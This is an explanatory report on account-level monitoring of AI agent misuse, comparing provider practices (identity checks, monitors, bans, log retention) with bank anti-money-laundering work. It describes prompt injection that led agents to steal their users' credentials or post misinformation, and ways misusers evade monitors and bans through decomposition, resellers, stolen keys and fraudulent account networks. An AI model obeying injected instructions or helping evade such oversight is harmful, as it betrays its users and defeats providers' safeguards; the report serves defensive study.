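# Account-Level Monitoring and Enforcement Against Misuse of AI Agents

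## Agents, accounts and the comparison with bank monitoring

Account-level monitoring and enforcement is how companies that sell AI agents find and respond to customers who use the agents for harm. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a desktop, over many steps and with little supervision. The provider is the company that runs the agent and controls access to it through accounts. An account may belong to a person, an organisation, or an end user of a business customer. Providers record what happens on these accounts, score it for signs of harm, investigate the accounts that look worst, and warn, restrict or ban the holders.

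For decades, banks have monitored very large numbers of mostly honest customers to find the few who are laundering money, and they have had to learn how to handle the many false alarms. The sequence of steps they follow carries over quite well to AI providers, but these providers lack several of the conditions that make it workable at a bank.

### One session, step by step

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. At each step, the model reads the whole conversation so far and produces either text or a request to use a tool. The tool's output then becomes part of the conversation for the next step.

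Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of asking Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The customer's program sends Claude this instruction with a list of 17 available actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. After receiving a screenshot of the desktop, Claude replies that it will open the web browser and requests a click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a new screenshot. The program performs the click and sends back the new image. In a later turn, Claude might request three actions at once: clicking near the top of the screen, typing "pictures of cats" and taking another screenshot. The cycle repeats without user input until Claude stops requesting actions or the program reaches its limit on rounds. A session is one such run, including its instructions, tool calls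 and results.

In this arrangement, the customer's program carries out every action in an environment the customer controls, and Claude never connects to the machine directly. Anthropic sees only the requested actions and any screenshots sent back, so it doesn't know what else the machine is doing.

Consumer products hide the loop and let it run longer. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work in July 2026 (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). It acts across a user's apps and files, works on a project for hours, and can start tasks on a schedule or when a message arrives. Its remote browser can fill in public web forms to ask businesses for quotes, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It asks for confirmation before steps that are hard to undo, but otherwise keeps working after the user has left the conversation. At launch it could not sign in to websites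 or make payments.

### How misuse of an agent differs from a harmful answer

A person still has to act on a chatbot's harmful answer, whereas an agent takes the action itself and can harm people who never signed up for the product. Ten thousand requests for quotes from invented customers are an attack on the businesses that answer them, but each session may look like an ordinary request for one quote.

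Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 4,700 AI personas on fake dating apps. Over two weeks, the personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who believed the service was fully human. In another case, criminals who had broken into a software company collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic presents these as its most notable cases, not as typical misuse.

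*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Four in five had misused Claude Code, the company's programming agent. But 69% had used the models to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% to move through a victim's network after a break-in. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so these shares may not hold for misuse in general. Still, attacks that an agent carries out by itself seem to be rarer and more dangerous, and much misuse of agents is still preparation. Stopping these autonomous attacks quickly matters a good deal, because nobody can recall data stolen before a reviewer reads the log.

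Three further terms recur in this field:

- Decomposition is splitting a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless. In the set of attacks that Pramod and colleagues used, the parts numbered from three to thirteen, with a median of seven.
- Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that they divert it from what its user asked.
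- Dual-use activity is work that serves defenders and attackers alike. Searching software for flaws is the standard example.

### What each level of watching reveals

The smallest unit a provider can examine is a single message, which it can check on arrival before deciding whether to continue. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks ransomware development and mass data theft this way on its most capable models. This check is fast but excludes everything before and after the message.

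The record of a whole session shows the order of requests and what they add up to. Seven requests in a row may each look harmless but together form one intrusion. The record also shows whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page the agent had opened, which matters a great deal when deciding whom to blame.

Some harm can't be detected from a single session, even with a complete record of it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the page or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and only the pattern over many sessions distinguishes the two. Anthropic therefore has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time. Human reviewers check the accounts that look harmful,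 which can lead to warnings or bans. The account is also the lowest level at which a provider can act against a customer rather than only stop a piece of work.

An account can, however, have many users or be used by a thief. One account that Anthropic investigated, on which somebody had drafted a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, thieves used a company's stolen API key (the code that identifies a paying customer's software) for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider that looked only at the account would have blamed the victim of the theft. By looking at the whole organisation, a provider can check which users or keys the bad traffic comes from and whether the rest of the business looks normal. It can also compare different kinds of work.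 The dating-app conversations read as ordinary role-play, with no deception visible in any single exchange. But the same studio had used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documentation described a component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing them.

Groups of linked accounts are the next level above the organisation. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account would have sent fewer than six a day, and none would have stood out. Such a network can be detected through features its accounts share, such as internet proxies, types of payment card or identical prompts. *Clio*, a paper on Anthropic's system for clustering conversations across many users, likewise reports coordinated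 misuse that was not visible in individual conversations.

To monitor more widely, the provider must keep and link more records of what its customers do, even though most of those customers have done nothing wrong.

### How often a monitor is wrong

A monitor is a classifier or model that reads agent activity and scores it for signs of harm. A flag is the mark it puts on a message or session. An alert is a case the provider opens on an account when the account's flags or risk score pass some threshold. Four numbers describe how well this works, and a made-up example shows how they are related.

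Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are misusing the product, a base rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches 90 of them, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless accounts, a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the 1,089 flagged accounts investigators now face, 90 are misusing the product, so the monitor's precision is about 8%.

Eleven of every twelve accounts flagged in this example are innocent, even though the monitor is good, because misuse is rare. If 10% of accounts were misusing the product, the same monitor would catch 9,000 of them and wrongly flag 900 others, and its precision would be 91%. Figures from laboratory tests therefore need careful interpretation, since test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does. Pramod and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark and report recall at a false-positive rate below 10% instead of a measure that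 depends on the proportion of misuse. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a monitor checking the 100,000 accounts would flag 9,990 innocent customers to find 90 guilty ones.

### The bank's sequence and its counterpart

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* is the chapter on suspicious activity in the common manual that US bank examiners use. (FFIEC is the council through which federal bank regulators agree on examination standards, and BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act.) The chapter divides the work into identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report, and continuing to monitor. If we add opening the account at the start and possibly closing it at the end, these steps correspond to an AI provider's as follows.

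| Stage | At a bank | At an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Know-your-customer checks on identity and expected use | Sign-up and payment details; closer checks for some risky capabilities |
| Monitor | Filters compare transactions with rules, past activity and similar customers | Monitors score messages, sessions and whole accounts |
| Raise an alert | Unusual activity goes to trained staff | Flags or a risk score pass a threshold |
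| Investigate | Staff compare the activity with what they know of the customer | Reviewers read sessions and work out what the customer was doing |
| Report | A confidential suspicious activity report goes to the authorities | The provider may share findings with governments or other companies |
| Restrict or close | The bank applies its own criteria for closing accounts | The provider warns, restricts or bans |

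Banks review an alert before treating the activity as suspicious. A customer who inherits money or sells a house will trigger an alert, and under FFIEC's guidance the time limit for reporting starts only after a review has found the activity suspicious. The bank can then report what looks wrong without having to prove a crime, and the police investigate the offence.

An AI provider has no such division of labour. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's stages as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Disrupting means banning the accounts, and sharing happens "when relevant". A bank's process therefore leads to a report, after which the account may well stay open, while the provider's leads to a ban that it must justify with evidence it gathered itself.

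Some people want AI companies to monitor customers more like banks do. BlueDot Impact, which publishes explainers on AI safety, describes how the companies could borrow customer due diligence from banks for models with dangerous capabilities. They would verify identity, ask about intended use, build a risk profile, monitor inputs and outputs, and report suspicious activity to law enforcement. BlueDot also warns that these checks cost money, take time, shut some users out, and tie a verified identity to conversations in which people may treat the model as a therapist.

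### Where the comparison fails

Banks mostly see amounts, dates and counterparties, while providers see content, which makes monitoring harder in some ways and easier in others. The closest banking equivalent to decomposition is structuring, in which a customer breaks up a large cash deposit to stay under the $10,000 level at which the bank must report it. FFIEC describes filters for this, such as one that looks for $3,000 transactions adding up to $30,000 over 15 days. Such a filter only has to add up amounts, but requests to an agent have no common unit, so a person or model has to interpret what they would accomplish together. Content can also reveal a purpose that payment records would not. One researcher working on redesigned toxins wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, and so revealed to Anthropic that the work belonged to a national research programme. Reading at that depth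 is also far more intrusive than reading a list of payments.

The legal basis for monitoring also differs. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US banks to keep records and file reports (FDIC, *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control*, 2025). Examiners review how banks meet these requirements, and federal law shields banks from civil liability for the reports they make. Most AI providers act under their own terms. The 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues, for example, lost access for violating Anthropic's own Usage Policy. The European Union is a partial exception. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt read it in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice adds extensive measures against misuse. However, those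 duties apply mainly to the model, while a bank's duties apply to its dealings with each customer.

Money laundering also has settled legal definitions. As FFIEC acknowledges, a bank's decision to report is still a matter of judgement, but the staff know what they are looking for. With dual-use work, a provider can read every word and still be unsure whether the user intends harm. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers. The atlas could equally have been used to design paralysing agents. Anthropic concluded that a classifier that cannot identify intent cannot allow the benefit while preventing the harm, and that access to such capabilities should depend on knowing who the user is. It banned the account because the researcher had evaded its rules on which countries it serves, so the ban did not resolve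 whether the toxin work was misuse.

Finally, an agent may do harm that its user never asked for. Banks face a similar problem when thieves use stolen cards and passwords, but the thief is a different person from the customer. Under prompt injection, the real customer is logged in and has given an innocent instruction. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an agent that publishes news summaries for an organisation, takes in a poisoned source, and posts misinformation from the official account without anyone reviewing it. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a demonstration in which hidden text on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal its own user's credentials and code.

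Agents also go wrong with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), published when the company released an early browser agent, separates misuse from model mistakes and counts prompt injection as a mistake. It lists refusals, blocked websites, automated checks and human review as safeguards against misuse, and confirmation requests, limits on tasks and closer supervision by the user as safeguards against mistakes. A ban is a remedy for misuse. If a malicious web page has hijacked an agent, banning the account removes a user who was deceived but leaves the page in place.

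## Establishing who holds an account and recognising banned users who return

A ban works only if the provider recognises the banned person when they return. That depends on what the provider learned at sign-up, which for an ordinary AI subscription may be little more than an email address and a payment card. Banks are better placed to recognise returning customers because the law requires them to establish their customers' identities.

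### What banks ask, and a proposal to copy it

A US bank first identifies a customer by collecting a name, date of birth, address and identification number and checking them against documents or other records. It also asks what the account is for, so that it can later spot transactions that are unusual for that customer, such as weekly cash deposits by a translator. If the customer is a company, the bank looks for its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. Under federal rules in force since 2018, these include anyone with a stake of at least 25% and one person who runs the company. The bank applies enhanced checks to customers who pose a higher risk, such as some foreign banks, and monitors them more closely afterwards. These steps make up customer due diligence, the core of know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

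Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending this practice to the companies, mostly cloud services, that rent out chips for training AI. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting advanced AI computing from them. Export controls stopped Chinese buyers from importing the best chips but not from using the same chips remotely. Egan and Heim wanted the government to set a threshold in total computing operations, which a cloud company can calculate from the chip-hours it already bills. Above that threshold, the company would verify the customer, keep records, look for fraud, report customers who matched the government's high-risk profiles, and refuse those the government named. They saw an advantage over controls on the chips themselves, because a cloud company can cut off a customer's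 access at any moment, while an exported chip cannot be recalled.

The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The threshold would have picked out a small number of very large customers who train models, and Egan and Heim did not cover the computing that runs finished models. Someone can misuse an AI agent with just a subscription, so AI providers have built their own identity checks. A customer's actions or requests usually trigger these checks, rather than the amount of computing they buy.

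### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. Its help page from 13 April, preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, mentions identity verification "for a few use cases". The current version, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, adds checks on businesses. Persona, an outside company, carries out the checks. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

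Passing Anthropic's identity check mostly lets a customer keep using Claude. Anthropic warns that it may still ban a verified account, for instance after repeated violations of its Usage Policy. Users may face the check when they try to use certain capabilities, or during what Anthropic calls routine platform integrity checks. Anthropic can also require it of accounts that show signs of abuse, such as reselling Claude or connecting from a country the company does not serve, and it bans those that fail. The company has not disclosed what share of users will face the check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

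By a bank's standards, this check is thorough about identity but thin on everything else. Anthropic's list of what applicants should have ready includes nothing about what they want Claude for or who owns the organisation. Leaving out ownership matters because an applicant could be a shell company. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax used a shell company, with no obvious link to itself, to run a service that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect users' conversations as training data. A registration number would confirm that such a company exists, but finding out who is behind it would take a question about beneficial owners and probably further investigation.

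### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI checks users' identities for particular kinds of work. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, along with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it cannot tell from a request to find software flaws whether the person asking is a defender or an attacker, so the programme also considers the person's identity.

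According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), any logged-in user could use the model's advanced abilities at launch, but customers who often used the riskier dual-use ones had to verify their identity to keep access to them. Verified users could do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), take malware apart and look for exploitable flaws. OpenAI kept monitoring these users, and those who frequently asked for plainly harmful actions could lose access.

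OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* gives an example of how verifying a user changed what the model would do. When an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5 to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, it refused and offered ways to detect vulnerable versions instead. For a verified user, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. It refused when the verified user then asked it to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model OpenAI reserved for a smaller group of defenders, built the tool for that request.

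In August 2026 OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue relaxes the filters that otherwise block security work on general-purpose models, and Red adds models trained specifically for that work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often the company's models would carry out requests for advanced techniques, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

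OpenAI requires more proof for broader access. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, hold a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the holder is the one signing in. Enrolling switches off sign-in by password or text message. Before approving an applicant, OpenAI also considers their intended use and ability to contribute to security. Red is for organisations, which need a separate approval. They need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most powerful model in Red. An approved organisation has to switch on access for particular staff or projects, and may not resell it or build it into products for its own customers. Blue does not relax any restrictions on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

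A parallel programme for biology admits only organisations, and only after OpenAI has verified them and reviewed what they want to do. OpenAI states in its system card for the GPT-6 models that neither programme removes monitoring or permits the most dangerous kinds of help. When a customer's work sets off an alert, OpenAI can also invite the customer to apply for trusted access before it considers a ban.

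Daybreak resembles bank due diligence more closely than Anthropic's check does, because OpenAI asks about purpose. OpenAI still has to take much of the answer on trust. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they sign legal attestations. But an agent's session may not show who owns the target machine, so a verified professional who exceeds a client's permission can look much like one who stays within it.

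### Users behind a business customer

Providers learn little about an account's other users by checking the account holder. Many businesses build products on a provider's model and send all their users' requests through one account. If a company sells a coding assistant to 20,000 people and a few of them misuse it, the misuse appears to the provider to come from a single customer.

Banks face the problem when they hold accounts for other banks and process payments through them for people they have never met. But the other bank usually has a legal duty to know its customers, while a software company generally has none. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* only advises that businesses should generally make their users register and log in, adding that asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces the risk further.

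OpenAI avoids this problem with its most dangerous cyber models by not giving its partners' clients access. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, security partners may use the models on a client's behalf, but only the partner has access. This restriction would hardly work for general-purpose models, because business customers use them to serve their own users.

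For those models, OpenAI has a field called `safety_identifier`. With each request, the business sends a string that stands for the user who made it and stays the same for that user. OpenAI recommends hashing the user's email address or username to produce the string. A hash is a calculation that always turns the same input into the same output and is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then tell that forty suspicious requests came from one user without learning who that user is.

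OpenAI's response depends on the danger. Under its *Safety checks*, which currently cover biology and chemistry, OpenAI may first hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models entirely, and says it cannot currently unblock it. Under the milder *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the user's access to the cyber models, apparently for seven days, after warnings and a human review.

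Without identifiers, the penalty affects every user. In the cyber case, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. In the biology case, it returns errors and sends a warning email, then stops the organisation's access to the model if the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days. At the coding company, 19,999 users could lose their tool because of one bad user, in effect a wrongful ban.

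Intermediaries make it more likely that a block on one person will affect others. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes requests from many applications to many providers. According to OpenRouter's *User tracking*, requests without a user identifier all share one identity across the developer's account, so a provider's block on one person can affect all the developer's users.

Identifiers are optional, and OpenAI relies on the business that assigns them to give each person one identifier and to stop blocked users from signing up again. Identifiers also don't carry over automatically between OpenAI's programming interfaces. If the business doesn't pass a user's identifier along, that user's record is split, which makes it harder to combine evidence across sessions.

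The scheme also depends on the business being honest, and some are not. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes a painful and sometimes long-lasting fever, in ways relevant to how it spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs. Anthropic banned every account it could connect with the platform. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention.

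### How banned users return, and what gives them away

That operator was unusual mainly in being caught twice. Banned users can buy access from a reseller, who holds accounts under other names and forwards their requests. They can use passwords or API keys stolen from legitimate customers, or open many accounts under false names and accept losing some. They can also switch to another provider. These routes often overlap. For example, proxy services that resell Claude have operated thousands of accounts, using false identities, fake or stolen credit cards, and keys belonging to real companies.

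A document check makes each false account more expensive to set up, but it does nothing about a stolen API key, because the key's owner may have passed every check the provider has. Physical security keys do not help with stolen API keys either, since they protect only the sign-in page. To detect this kind of theft, the provider depends on noticing that an account's activity no longer matches the customer's usual behaviour.

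To connect a new account with a banned one, providers compare payment methods, the devices or software that send the requests, network addresses, and behaviour such as timing and wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives several examples. Accounts that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic traced them to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, the information sent with a request besides its text. Metadata from another set of accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and could corroborate the finding.

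One shared feature is weak evidence that a new account belongs to a banned user, since a university's students may share network addresses and a family may share a credit card. Suppose a provider gains a million new accounts in a month, and 1% of innocent newcomers match some banned account on a network feature. Acting on that match alone would wrongly penalise about 10,000 people. Requiring a second match that also occurs by chance in 1% of cases would leave about 100 of them, and a third such match would leave about one. The real number of false matches would be higher, because these figures assume that the features are independent and they often are not. Colleagues who share an office network, for example, may well share a company card too.

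Behaviour can reveal more than any of these, but often only when many requests are examined together. Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. Many honest customers might send it, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, which made an innocent explanation hard to believe.

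A link to known accounts can also change what kind of account an investigator thinks they are looking at. The reseller's relay behind the smallpox-family grant application might have passed for one virologist's account, but it logged in through internet proxies also used by an account farm that Anthropic had already banned.

### The distillation networks

Anthropic says the largest account networks it has described were used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, rather than for attacking people. AI companies legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of covertly distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts to three of them. Its September report covers seven developers, including those three. The table gives Anthropic's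 counts for the six developers for which it published any.

| Developer | Anthropic's February report | Anthropic's September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; resale through a shell company |
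| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

These are Anthropic's own figures about companies that compete with it, and outsiders cannot check the attributions. The two reports cover different periods, and Anthropic improved its detection in between, so the increase may partly reflect better detection. It is harder to explain the return of all three original developers that way, since Anthropic had already exposed them publicly in February. Anthropic says that by the summer Moonshot and DeepSeek were using Claude on a larger scale than before.

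Alibaba's case shows how a network of accounts can keep operating after bans. When Anthropic banned the first of its two main pools, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the developers were buying access from the same proxy services. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Ordinary criminals can also use such services. The studio behind the fake dating apps got its access to Claude through Chinese resellers.

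Some accounts are much more visible than others. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account if it spread them evenly. Xiaomi's accounts would have averaged about 13 a day, and those in the Moonshot relay described earlier fewer than six. A volume limit might catch accounts like Alibaba's, but it would have to be impractically low to catch those in the Moonshot relay.

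Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious activity to the organisation responsible and act against all the accounts that organisation holds, instead of treating each account separately. It has also tightened verification for student, start-up and security-research accounts, which it found fraudsters exploited most. Tracing an organisation takes longer than closing an account, and some of the abuse presumably continues in the meantime, but banning accounts one at a time does little to stop a network that can replace any of them overnight.

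### Objections to identity checks

Some people cannot pass Anthropic's identity check. Anthropic accepts physical documents from most countries but rejects digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs, so a refugee with temporary papers may have nothing acceptable to show. US banking rules, by contrast, let banks verify a customer without documents, for example by checking public databases. Anthropic lets people retry and provides a help form for those who still fail.

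It can also reply that it asks for documents only in certain cases, but one of those cases is an account that looks abusive, whose holder must pass an identity check or lose the account. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 999 innocent accounts along with 90 guilty ones. An identity check would let most of the innocent users keep their accounts, which is much better than banning them on suspicion. But if 3% of them had no acceptable document, about 30 innocent people would lose their accounts. Some of the guilty users would also pass, because a genuine passport doesn't show how its holder has used the account.

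OpenAI's programme excludes a different group, because Red does not take applications from individuals. An independent researcher may do the same work as a security firm's employee and still be unable to apply. OpenAI makes a few exceptions but does not take applications for them.

Identity checks take away the anonymity of every user who complies. ID Tech Wire reports that privacy advocates object to AI platforms requiring millions of users to provide identity data to gain access. It also cites a warning from the US Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, about a few verification vendors holding so much sensitive data.

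Anthropic responds that Persona, not Anthropic, stores the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic does not use them for training or marketing. Those are meaningful limits, but Anthropic can still look up the records when it needs them and will hand over data in response to valid legal demands. The limits therefore do little for a user who fears a government more than a company. With hashed identifiers, a provider can sometimes exclude a person without learning their name, but only because some other business knows who the person is, or at least keeps track of them.

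Verification may also create a market in verified accounts. Banks have long dealt with money mules, people who let criminals use accounts opened in their own names, and AI providers can expect something similar. A document check shows who opened the account, and a physical key makes it difficult for a thief to sign in, but neither prevents the owner from letting somebody else use it. OpenAI prohibits sharing or selling Daybreak access, but it can enforce the rule only where it notices a breach. The argument for checking anyway is that a verified person loses more from a ban than someone using an invented identity, because a legal identity is hard to replace and can legitimately be used for only one account.

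In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI lists failures by its identity vendor, and failures to stop banned users from returning under new identities, among the ways a bad actor could reach its most capable systems. It also expects its vetting to sometimes admit the wrong applicant, which is one reason it keeps monitoring people after approving them. OpenAI seems right to treat identity checks as fallible. They make it harder for banned users to return and give investigators somewhere to start, but if a provider relaxed its monitoring of verified accounts, people would have more reason to buy those accounts.

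The hardest objection to answer is that determined users will go elsewhere. The platform used by the chikungunya researchers sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse, and its developers tested before each release that none reached Claude by accident. Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company, expressly because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. Companies can partly address this by sharing intelligence, but that does little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, because there is no account to close and only the user sees the sessions.

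When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, it conceded that it expected models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. It argued that defenders should have such tools first. Another argument for restricting access is that people who move to a weaker model get less help. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu who had used only its weakest class of models, because the safeguards on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that these models had helped mainly with clerical tasks. This benefit lasts only as long as the less guarded models stay well behind, and the distillation networks exist to help them catch up.

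## Deciding what to record and who may read it

Identity checks establish who opened an account. To find out what the holder does with it, a provider has to record the agent's sessions and have a person or a model read the records. Banks have less to decide because the law specifies which records they must keep.

### What a session leaves behind

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to find a client's unpaid invoice and enter it in the accounts. The log of that session would contain her instruction, a screenshot of her inbox showing the subject lines of a dozen unrelated emails, every click and command the agent requested, the text of the invoice, and perhaps the password to the accounting system. If the agent looked up the supplier online, the log would also include the supplier's web pages. The client, the supplier and the people who wrote the emails never agreed to the provider's terms and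 probably don't know the log exists.

An agent's log contains whatever was on the screen, whereas a chat log mostly contains what the user decided to type. An agent's log can also reveal more than a bank statement, since it might include a letter from a clinic where the statement would show only a payment. According to Sumers and colleagues, a single interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) of mixed text and images.

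Parts of a session may be kept for different lengths of time. OpenAI's API for agents produces abuse monitoring logs, which OpenAI uses to enforce its policies and keeps for up to 30 days. It also produces application state, which the product needs to work and which OpenAI keeps until the customer deletes it. Files that an agent creates in a temporary workspace on OpenAI's servers disappear when the workspace expires, and any outside service the agent calls keeps data under its own policy. An investigator might therefore be able to read a request for malware after the file the agent created is gone.

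A log full of working passwords and access keys is worth stealing, so there is a good case for removing them before storage. But they can also be evidence of a crime, as the 2,100 stolen sets of login tokens were in the break-in described earlier. A provider could store a hash of each credential instead of the credential itself, as OpenAI recommends for user identifiers. The provider could then see that the same key had appeared in two accounts without being able to use it.

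### Keeping content, metadata or scores

The least intrusive record is metadata, such as times, volumes, network addresses and the names of the tools an agent used. Metadata was enough for Anthropic to trace some distillation accounts to particular researchers. It would help much less in distinguishing a click farm from someone testing a web page, because both could produce the same metadata.

Providers can also keep a monitor's scores and discard the text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even when its agreement with a business customer bars it from storing prompts or outputs. Accumulated scores can justify some suspicion, since forty flags in a week are stronger evidence than one. However, in the earlier example eleven of every twelve flagged accounts were innocent. Reviewers normally tell innocent accounts from guilty ones by reading the sessions, which they can't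 do if the provider has kept only the scores.

### How long providers keep content, and who reads it

The table compares OpenAI's terms with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and AWS's *Data retention*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hosts other companies' models through its Bedrock service. All four rows cover developer and business access, not consumer subscriptions.

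| Service | Usual period | Longer periods | Who may read content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | If the law requires it or preventing harm reasonably needs it | OpenAI staff, unless the customer has an approved exemption |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | – | Authorised employees, after a flag |
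| Claude Fable models on Bedrock | Up to 30 days | – | AWS staff, but not Anthropic |

A thirty-day retention period would barely cover the theft described earlier, in which criminals used a company's API key for about three weeks. It would not cover Alibaba's distillation campaign, which ran from May to July. Anthropic's longer retention period for flagged content helps only if the activity was flagged at the time. Decomposition produces sessions that each look harmless, so the early parts of a slow attack are the most likely to have been deleted by the time anyone investigates. US banks, by comparison, must keep most of the relevant records for five years.

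Keeping flagged content longer also affects innocent customers. Under Anthropic's terms, an automated flag is enough for this, so the company could keep conversations from each of the 999 innocent accounts in the earlier example for two years and a safety score for seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same periods for consumers. Unflagged chats that a consumer deletes leave Anthropic's systems within 30 days, unless the user has agreed to let the company train on them, in which case it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years.

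Software does most of the reading. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which concerns its most capable models, says that no employee can read retained conversations by default. A reviewer needs a reason, such as a flag, and must use a controlled system that records every access in a log the reviewer cannot alter. The log should deter a curious employee if somebody outside the review team checks it, though it doesn't prevent access. Anthropic offers eligible organisations their own access logs, so they can do some of the checking.

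Two AWS documents differ slightly on which Fable traffic humans may review. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, while AWS's retention page allows review of any request. For OpenAI's commercial models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic.

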